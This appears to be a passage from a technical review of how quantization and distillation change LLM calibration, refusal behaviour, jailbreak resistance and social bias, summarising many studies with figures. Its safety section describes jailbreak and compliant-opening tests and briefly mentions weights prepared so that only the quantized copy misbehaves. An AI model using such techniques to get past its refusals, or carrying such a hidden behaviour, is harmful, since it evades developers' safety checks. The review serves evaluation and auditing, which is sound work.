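Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the sum runs over the bins. Perfect agreement gives zero. In the invented example below, an original and two copies choose the same answers to 1,000 yes/no questions.

| Confidence bin | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Original's confidence (%) | Overconfident copy (%) | Underconfident copy (%) |
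|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 200 | 60 | 61 | 64 | 52 |
| 65–85% | 300 | 75 | 76 | 84 | 66 |
| Above 85% | 500 | 95 | 94 | 99 | 86 |
| ECE | | | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.088 |

For the overconfident copy, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.055. All three models score 82% and no answer flips, so neither recovery nor the flip rate would show a difference. Yet the overconfident copy is 99% sure of answers that are wrong 5% of the time, five times the 1% error rate that 99% confidence implies.

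ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. To find out, researchers subtract accuracy from mean confidence, which gives +5.5 points for the first copy and −8.8 for the second. ECE also doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 82% of the time and gave every answer 82% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for spotting errors. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

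### The 2024 results for GPTQ

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the question. It covered 13 models from the BLOOM, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers made 4-bit GPTQ copies of the models and tested them on six sets of common-sense, science and reading questions. The table shows the average probabilities, in percent, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

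| Model | True answer, original → copy | Chosen answer, original → copy |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.2 → 45.2 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.4 → 49.8 | 96.5 → 96.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1 → 59.7 | 96.9 → 96.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.8 → 53.7 | 96.8 → 96.5 |

All four drops in the true answer's probability are statistically significant. They probably reflect lower accuracy more than lower confidence, since the copies were right less often but about as confident in the answers they chose. These models give almost all the probability to the answer they choose, so the true answer's average probability nearly equals accuracy (61.1% and 61.3%, respectively, for the original Mistral).

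Calibration error on HellaSwag, measured with a variant of ECE, rose most for LLaMA-7B, from 0.378 to 0.419. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it fell by about 0.03 for the smallest BLOOM and OPT models.

Proskurina and colleagues also found that probabilities changed most on questions where the original model had low confidence. Answers to these questions are also likely to flip, because the top two answers have similar probabilities. Part of this pattern comes from how log-odds convert to probabilities. If rounding adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds, a probability of 50% rises to 55%, but one of 98% rises only to 98.4%.

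### Newer measurements

Later studies mostly find small changes in ECE, and they disagree about whether it tends to get worse. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on nine tests. NF4 copies had higher ECE than the originals in 67% of the 72 combinations of model and test, and GPTQ copies made with generic calibration text did in 58–65%. The average increase for NF4 was only 0.012 on one group of tests and 0.015 on the other.

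*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared 8-bit and NF4 copies of eight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, with the originals on five tests. It found that quantization did not consistently raise or lower expected calibration error (ECE). Of the 80 changes in ECE, 11 had confidence intervals that excluded zero, and 6 of those 11 were improvements. Chance alone would produce about 4 such intervals. Equivalence tests placed 48 of the changes within 0.02 of zero and 68 within 0.03.

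The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues count every increase, however small, and an average increase of 0.015 would be within the 0.02 margin. Half of the changes in the other study come from 8-bit copies, which should differ less from their originals.

The largest increase in calibration error that Abbas and colleagues found was 0.154, for the NF4 copy of SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ. The correct answer was yes for 62% of the questions, but the original answered yes to 58% and the copy to only 19%. Adding one constant to the copy's score for "yes" turned the increase into a decrease of 0.031, so the researchers attribute the increase to a shift in response bias. Anyone using the copy without this correction would still get badly calibrated probabilities.

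Harsher rounding can make a model badly overconfident. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) applied plain rounding to a model with 0.6 billion weights and tested it on multiple-choice questions.

| Bits | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.0 | 48.7 | 0.183 |
| 6 | 67.9 | 51.2 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 68.3 | 35.1 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 25.4 | 0.514 |

At 4 bits, expected calibration error (ECE) nearly doubled because accuracy fell while confidence did not. By contrast, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 4-bit models were slightly less confident than their originals in most cases, and that Llama-2-7B's confidence dropped by 13% on one test.

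A quantized model's confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the original's. On six of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, the originals averaged 84.2% confidence when right and 70.7% when wrong. The NF4 copies averaged 83.5% and 71.0%, so the gap narrowed by about 1 point. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M on 3,000 trivia questions with free-text answers. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 across four subjects at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 in Q5_K_M, with the subjects in the same order. The reshaping in the title appears only in another measure, which divides by a small, unstable quantity.

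Quantization can have a larger effect on whether a model decides to answer at all. Yang and colleagues asked models whether a passage contained the answer to a question. GPTQ copies agreed with their originals 74% of the time when calibrated on Wikipedia text, and 85% when calibrated mainly on questions where the original was unsure. Without Llama-3.2-1B, the second figure was 94%.

### Using a second copy to detect errors

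If rounding mostly changes answers that a model is unsure of, disagreement between two copies might reveal likely errors. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this idea at Intel with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. An 8-bit copy answers a multiple-choice question, and a copy with fewer bits reads the same prompt. The warning score is 1 minus the probability that the second copy assigns to the first copy's answer. In one case, the 8-bit copy assigned 89% probability to a wrong answer and the 6-bit copy assigned it 36%, for a score of 0.64.

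The researchers used plain rounding to make nine low-precision copies of the smaller model and three of the larger. They used half of 8,398 questions to choose the best copy and score, and the other half to test them. For comparison, they also tried the entropy, or spread, of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, and running the 8-bit copy again with the options reordered. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Cost is the amount of weight data the extra run reads, relative to one run of the 8-bit copy.

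| Signal | Extra cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8-bit copy's own entropy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| The 8-bit copy with reordered options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement between versions of a model at different precisions detected errors no better than the model's own uncertainty did. Adding disagreement to the model's confidence raised AUROC by 0.009 for the smaller model and by 0.003 for the larger, though the larger model's gain was within the noise. When the smaller model answered only the 80% of questions it was surest of, its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.7% using entropy to measure certainty, and to 53.8% using disagreement.

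The second copy adds little because its signal mostly duplicates the first copy's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Copies of one model also share its mistakes, and on one question both gave the same wrong answer a probability of at least 96%. More coarsely quantized copies were worse detectors, and at 3 bits the AUROC was 0.47, slightly below chance. Random noise of the same size as 4-bit rounding error worked about as well, so the signal does not seem specific to quantization. The result may not hold for larger models or for better methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which Khan and T did not test.

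### Whether rescaling repairs the loss

The simplest way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In the invented example, a temperature of 1.5 would change the overconfident copy's 64%, 84% and 99% to about 59.5%, 75.1% and 95.5%. This would reduce ECE from 0.055 to 0.004 without changing any answers.

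Rescaling also works well on real questions similar to those used to fit it. Khan and T fitted a related correction that used three measures of confidence on half of their questions. On the other half, it cut the 8-bit copies' ECE from 0.181 to 0.014 for the smaller model and from 0.212 to 0.021 for the larger. A correction based on entropy alone left the larger model's ECE at 0.073. Most of the error was probably present before quantization, since the 8-bit copies were almost as accurate as the 16-bit models.

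Yang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each combination of model and test. Averaged over six tests, the NF4 copies' expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015 higher than the originals' before scaling and 0.050 lower after it. The comparison favours the copies because the originals' probabilities were left unscaled. It shows that scaling can improve a copy's calibration, but not that the copy would match an original scaled the same way.

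A single temperature can't undo flips, because it never changes which option is most probable. It can even move a copy further from its original. In another of the team's tests, an adaptive temperature left agreement with the original at 82% and increased the average distance between the two models' probabilities by more than a third.

An application that uses a confidence threshold can choose a new threshold for a quantized or distilled copy. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on a school science test. The error rate stayed below the 10% target every time, but the share of questions the models answered changed more with quantization.

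In longer answers, a single temperature is a compromise. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, found that a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B spread its next-token probabilities more widely than the original. At a temperature of 0.6, the copy had the same average entropy as the original at 0.74. A lower temperature helps where both models rank the same token first, but where rounding has changed the first choice, a higher temperature gives the original's choice a better chance. Changed first choices are rare but account for most of the KL divergence, so the best single temperature was 1.01.

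With that setting and no cut-off for unlikely tokens, the copy's score on mathematics problems rose from 24% to 51%. Much of the gain came from fewer answers repeating endlessly, as the share that hit the length limit fell from 89% to 48%. A 4-bit MXFP4 copy had a smaller shift in entropy and lost much less accuracy, so there was less to recover.

### Students and their teachers

Distillation on probabilities trains a student to copy its teacher's confidence, justified or not. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured the effect on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. One student learned from the teacher's output probabilities and another from a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activations.

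| Model | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5 | 44.7 | +29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's probabilities | 48 | 26.6 | +21 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5 | 29.4 | +6.1 |

The first student was also overconfident, though by fewer points than its teacher. The probe was well calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy, and its student was much better calibrated than the first. Both students scored only a little above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the result may not hold for more capable students.

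A student's calibration also depends on what it is trained to predict. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained only on the teacher's top choice were well calibrated about what the teacher would choose, while students trained on its full probabilities were not. Being calibrated about the teacher doesn't make a student calibrated about the truth, because it can correctly assign 90% probability to its teacher's choice even if the teacher is right only 70% of the time.

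The main evidence on stated confidence comes from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B trained by self-distillation. The teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. This information justifies the teacher's high stated confidence, but the student learns to state high confidence without seeing the solution.

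Distillation narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, although they argue that it makes overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose more. On science questions, for example, one form of distillation raised Qwen's average stated confidence from 90% to 97% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The models remained badly overconfident in most cases, typically by 30 points or more.

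The researchers then replaced the stated confidence in the training text with the student's own success rate over several attempts. The difference on science questions fell to between −12 and −3 points for Qwen, but one version of Olmo was still 23 points overconfident. The teacher and student start as the same model, so these experiments do not show how well a small student such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B matches the confidence of a much larger teacher.

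## Refusal, jailbreak resistance and bias after quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid stereotyping people. They usually test this behaviour on the original, while many users run a quantized copy made by someone else. A copy that does well on ordinary benchmarks may not refuse the same requests as the original, though users may assume it does. Von Rad and colleagues found that the share of performance a compressed model kept was almost unrelated to its safety score. Someone can also prepare a model's weights so that only the quantized copy misbehaves, but the studies below concern ordinary quantization.

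### Whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests on six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The study compared six baselines, 34 GGUF copies from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, and 11 AWQ or GPTQ copies at 4 bits, for a total of 51 model-format pairs. Nine copies were what Kadadekar calls a "hidden danger", meaning that their quality score fell by no more than 2 points while their refusals fell by at least 10.

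| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
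| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

These losses are too large to be noise. The published changes are consistent with a test set of 220 prompts, and if 20% of the verdicts flipped, the standard error would be about 3 points. Seven of the nine copies were made with AWQ or GPTQ. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of a sixth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, declined in both quality and refusal rate, so an ordinary quality check would catch the problem.

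The 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) copies did much better. According to an AI judge, none of their refusal rates changed by more than 2.7 points. One of the six still failed Kadadekar's full set of safety checks, and 220 prompts are too few to rule out a drop of several points in any one copy's refusal rate.

The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar's two other main quality measures also measure similarity between texts, and a fluent wrong answer can score well on all three. The study therefore shows that a steady similarity score does not guarantee steady refusals. It is weaker evidence about how the models would do on harder capability tests, which might have revealed damage that BERTScore missed.

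The largest refusal losses also came with gains of more than 8 points in BERTScore, which suggests that something besides the rounding changed. The GGUF copies ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other software. The baseline for the 7B models was an 8-bit GGUF copy, according to Chimeraforge's own *Technical Report 134 v3*. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Mistral therefore differed from their baseline in software as well as format, and a difference in how the programs lay out a chat prompt could by itself change refusals.

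Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. If quality had no relation to safety in any model, the signs would be random, and across six models, random signs would be mixed 97% of the time. The result gives no support for using quality as a stand-in for safety, but it does not show that the relation reverses from one model to another.

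The wording of refusals may be an easier warning sign to check. Copies that refused less often also tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. Kadadekar combined four such features into an index that flagged all nine copies that met the definition and a tenth that narrowly missed it. It cleared 23 of the other 35. However, Kadadekar tuned the index on the same copies, so it may do worse on new ones.

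### Two 4-bit copies that shifted in opposite directions

Kaya looked for smaller changes with tighter controls, using the same three models as the 8-bit comparison above (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). Kaya compared each copy with its original using McNemar's test and set an equivalence margin of 5 points. The baseline was the 8-bit copies, whose overall compliance rates had barely changed.

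The main 4-bit format was plain rounding in groups of 64. In one test of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get around a model's refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 14.0). Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied on 13. The 8-bit copy's rate differed from the original's by 1.3 points, which is small enough to be noise.

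The 4-bit copy seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in the style of a jailbreak, whether or not they were harmful, rather than better at recognising harm. Kaya also tried 210 harmless requests written in that style, and the copy refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% for the original. That comparison was exploratory (p = 0.017, uncorrected for multiple tests), so it needs repeating. On 250 plainly worded safe requests, the refusal rate barely changed.

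Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way in the test that supplies the opening of a compliant reply, the same test used for the earlier 8-bit comparison. Its 4-bit copy gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Its rate on the ordinary jailbreak prompts did not change significantly. According to the AI judge, the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to their originals within the 5-point margin in the test with a supplied opening.

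A general loss of ability does not explain these shifts. Kaya measured ability by how well each copy predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts. By that measure, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least of the three models at 4 bits, yet it had the largest change on jailbreak prompts. An MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B lost more than the other 4-bit copies in the analysis, but with a supplied opening it gave harmful content about as often as the original. Kaya did not run a task benchmark, so a conventional capability test might still have shown a link between lost ability and these shifts.

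### Errors of equal size with different effects

Any large enough change to a model's weights might disturb refusals. To test whether size alone explains the shifts in refusals, Kaya changed the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in different patterns.

In the five-weight example near the start, rounding to 4 bits produced errors of 0, +0.03, +0.04, −0.03 and 0. A shuffled version might add +0.04, 0, −0.03, 0 and +0.03, which are the same errors attached to different weights. A mirrored version adds 0, −0.03, −0.04, +0.03 and 0, so every weight moves the same distance in the opposite direction. Kaya built shuffled and mirrored versions of the full models, as well as versions with random bell-shaped noise of the same overall size and versions with the real error halved or doubled.

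The table gives the change in compliance for each version, in points. Llama-3.2-3B answered the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen2.5-3B continued a supplied opening.

| Error added to the weights | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Twice the real error | −17.8 | +10.7 |
| Mirrored error | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
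| Random noise, three versions | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |

Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not on its size alone. The six shuffled and random versions, with errors of equal size, produced average shifts of −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen, and neither average differs clearly from zero. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and enlarging it made the shift larger.

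This does not mean that rounding is especially harmful or protective. The six shuffled versions of Llama had an average shift of −4.8 points and a standard deviation of about 5, so the real shift of −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen the distance is nearly three standard deviations, but six versions give only a rough estimate of the spread. The average for Llama's shuffled versions is also nearly half the real shift, so part of the effect may not depend on which weight gets which error. The safest conclusion is that errors of this size can move a model's refusals by several points in either direction, and that the result for one copy is weak evidence about another.

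Even the half-size error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, though it changed the model's log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per token. Anyone who checks copies by perplexity would probably miss a change that small.

The effects of real formats also varied unpredictably. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly, which is consistent with Kadadekar's results. For Qwen, Q4_K_M's extra bits do not explain this, because plain rounding in groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and still raised harmful replies by 4.1 points.

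### Refusals and the precision of the cache

A model can also stop refusing some harmful requests when its weights stay at 16 bits and only its key-value cache is quantized. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance, mainly on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. With a simple 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits.

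An ordinary test would have caught the problem with Qwen. At 6 bits, the model's perplexity was already 1,803 times the original's, and its score for following instructions had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral is a better example of a hidden loss, because its perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits. However, Mistral's 15.2% figure leaves out requests that only the compressed version refused, so it is not a net change.

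An 8-bit cache can also weaken refusal. In vLLM, Qwen lost 7.1% of its refusals with the E4M3 version of FP8 and 30.3% with E5M2, which has one fewer fraction bit. With a simulated 8-bit integer cache, it lost only 0.2%.

The best repair also depended on the model. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Giving each group of 64 numbers its own scale hardly helped Qwen, but it cut Mistral's loss from 15.2% to 7.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to whether refusals depend on the few channels with unusually large values, which set the rounding step for all the others.

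Severe compression can make a model refuse more safe requests and comply with more unsafe ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of a set of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. It had largely lost the ability to tell the two apart, so an audit that tested only one kind of request would have missed one of these failures.

### How scoring can distort the results

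Researchers usually identify refusals by searching replies for set phrases or by asking another model to judge, and the choice can change the result. Kadadekar's project used pattern matching to score AdvBench refusals, according to Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*. This method misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts replies that apologise before complying as refusals. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, the refusal rates from pattern matching and from the AI judge differed by 65 percentage points.

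Kadadekar's main finding does not depend on that choice. The AI judge's labels also showed large changes in refusal, up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. When a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and all nine copies still met the definition of a hidden danger. No person checked the labels, so both judges could have made the same mistakes.

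Kaya compared an AI judge with human labels for the test with a supplied opening. On Qwen2.5-3B, the judge marked 21.1% of replies as harmful, while Kaya, the only human labeller, marked 38.3%. Kaya had capped replies at 128 tokens, and many were cut off just as they began to comply. The human labels counted these replies as harmful, but the judge tended not to. The 4-bit copy was more harmful by both measures, by 6.2 points using the judge and 19.4 using the human labels, though the second figure is very uncertain (6.0 to 33.4).

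Incoherent text is another source of error. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested quantized copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 450 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The table also gives each copy's score on HumanEval, a programming test.

| Copy | Judged to comply (%) | Incoherent (%) | HumanEval (%) |
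|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 41.5 |
| INT8 | 59.8 | 3.8 | 40.9 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 60.2 | 7.6 | 38.4 |
| INT4 | 77.6 | 42.0 | 9.2 |

A judge can mistake incoherent output for compliance with an unsafe request because the output is not a refusal. This may help explain why the INT4 copy appeared far more willing than the original model to help with unsafe requests. When asked for a cruel insult, for example, the INT4 copy produced a loop of near-meaningless sentences about "insinuating".

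The published percentages imply that at least 16 points of the 21-point rise in compliance came from incoherent replies. The judge counted 349 of the INT4 copy's 450 replies as compliant, but only 261 of the 450 were coherent, so at most 58.0% were both. For the original, at least 53.6% were both. Coherent compliance therefore rose by no more than 4.4 points.

The INT4 copy may still have become more willing to comply when it could write a sensible answer. At least 61% of its coherent replies were compliant, compared with at most 58% of the original's. Repetitive text can also contain harmful material. The safest conclusion is that the copy was badly broken, as its programming score would have shown, and that its compliance rate is weak evidence about its safety training.

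The results for the larger Qwen3-4B are more informative, because its INT4 copy could still follow instructions (82.3%, compared with 83.3% for the original). Agnihotri and colleagues ran 300 examples per test. On DeceptionBench, compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. That is probably a real change, because the standard error would be only 3.2 points even if 30% of the verdicts flipped. On SORRY-Bench, compliance rose by 4.3 points with INT4 and fell by 3.7 with AWQ, and either change could be noise.

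Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of judging incoherent text, but they can miss the damage altogether. The INT4 copy of Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.0 points higher than the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even though 42% of its replies to unsafe requests were incoherent. In such tests, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers, so the model never has to write one. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, found that a multiple-choice safety test could not distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from a version with its refusals removed, although written answers to the team's own questions showed the difference clearly.

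### Social bias

Average bias scores often hide changes in individual answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to five quantized copies of each on 13 sets of questions. Questions in one set, BBQ, describe an ambiguous situation involving two people and ask, for example, which of them did something wrong. The correct answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell, and choosing a person can reveal a stereotype.

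Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, 13–14% of answers on BBQ and one other test set flipped between biased and unbiased. In a test of longer conversations, 21% flipped. As with accuracy, answers the original model was unsure of flipped most often.

After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the average scores had changed significantly, with no overall tendency towards more or less bias. Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9–13%. Larger models were not consistently less affected.

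Effects on particular groups can also cancel out. Averaged over the quantized copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points, while those about men rose by 7. The paper also reports changes from −14% to +18.6% "within the same model", but in its results the two extremes come from different models. The 14.1-point fall, for short people, was in a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B, and the 18.6-point rise, for men, was in a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B quantized by simple rounding. These extremes are also partly due to chance, because they were picked from so many combinations of group and copy. Averaged across all models, biased answers fell by only 1.1 points for short people and rose by only 1.6 for men.

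The evidence on open-ended answers is less certain because it depends on how a judge classifies them. Hua and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, as the judge. On some of their question sets, only 40–55% of the changes it flagged were real, so the flip rates for those sets are upper limits. Its findings of no change were usually correct.

Other studies suggest that tests for bias after quantization should examine models' written answers. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues used 13 benchmarks in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that quantization can reduce toxic language and has no significant effect on sentiment, but that stereotypes and unfair treatment tended to increase slightly when models generated text, especially under heavy compression.

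Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, reports a similar contrast for quantized Qwen and Gemma models, which still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions but showed bias in open-ended answers. Ferrara calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization. The evidence for an increase is weaker than that suggests, because Ferrara also notes that whether open-ended bias grows with compression depends on the judge. Biased answers from a quantized model don't show an increase by themselves, since the original may give them too.

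### Why audits disagree

Published audits differ even on the direction of quantization's effect on safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that every quantization technique they tested made models less safe. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Kaya cites their work as an example of little change at 4 bits or, for some models, more refusals.

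Audits also differ on which quantization methods are safest. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized versions of four models, and no method was consistently safest. At 4 bits, QUIK did best on Llama and worst on Mistral, while AWQ did best on Mistral and poorly on Llama. Kharinaev and colleagues also found quantization-aware training less safe than post-training quantization, whereas Chen and colleagues found the reverse. Quantization-aware training changes the weights by training on new text, so its effect on safety probably depends on that text as well as on the rounding.

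Kaya's experiment could explain part of the disagreement. If errors of equal size can make a model refuse either more or less often, audits of different copies will disagree about the direction of the change even when every measurement is correct. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often than the original, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original did. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy also refused less often, while Kaya's complied less often. The two researchers made their copies with different software, so the rounding errors would have differed. They also used different prompts and scorers, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

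The result for a single copy can depend on the prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's 10.3-point drop almost disappeared when Kaya used the same jailbreak prompts but supplied a generic compliant opening for the reply. The shift apparently depended on how the model began its reply. An audit that used only supplied openings would have found almost no change in this copy.

Selection can make the differences between audits look larger than they are. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B was 14.5 points less compliant than its original, and the copy of Qwen3-4B was 10.0 points more compliant. On the 400 new prompts, Llama's drop shrank to 10.3 points and Qwen's rise shrank to 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction. An audit that tests dozens of copies once and reports the largest changes will tend to overstate them in both directions.

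## What distilled students keep of their teachers' abilities

A distilled student has its own weights, so it gains only the abilities its training passes on. It can therefore score close to its teacher on tasks its training covered but fall far behind on others.

A small student has fewer weights in which to store facts, and it may be unable to complete a long solution even after training on thousands of them. Training makes the student more like its teacher only on the kinds of text in the training data. A student can also learn the teacher's style much faster than its knowledge, because the teacher's tone and layout appear in every sample, while any particular fact appears in few or none.

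### Equal scores, different answers

A student can fail to copy its teacher even when it has the capacity, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). They gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible, and trained them only on the teachers' probabilities. Then they counted how often student and teacher gave the same top answer on new items.

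| Task | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 74.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 |

The students scored slightly higher than their teachers but disagreed with them on 13.5% and 14.5% of items. The film reviews have only two possible labels, so when student and teacher disagreed on a review, one of them was right. This implies that the student corrected the teacher's errors on about 7.3% of reviews and made new errors on about 6.3%.

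More varied training images helped only a little. On another image test, the best agreement was about 86%. The main obstacle was the training process, because the students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images. One small network agreed with its teacher on 79% of them after the usual 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement approached 100% only when the student's starting weights were already more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's.

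These were small classifiers, not language models, but later work found similar results. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between student and teacher was again always below 100%. For language-model students, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak relation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its score. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably show whether a student will answer a particular question as its teacher would.

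### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In 2023, several developers announced small open models that came close to ChatGPT after training on its replies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

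Tests of knowledge gave a different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

A useful measure here is the share of the original gap that the training closed:

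share of gap closed = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

Training the 13B student on factual questions raised its score from 20 before distillation to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. Training it on varied conversations instead widened the gap by 45%. Both students had the same capacity, so the difference came from the training data.

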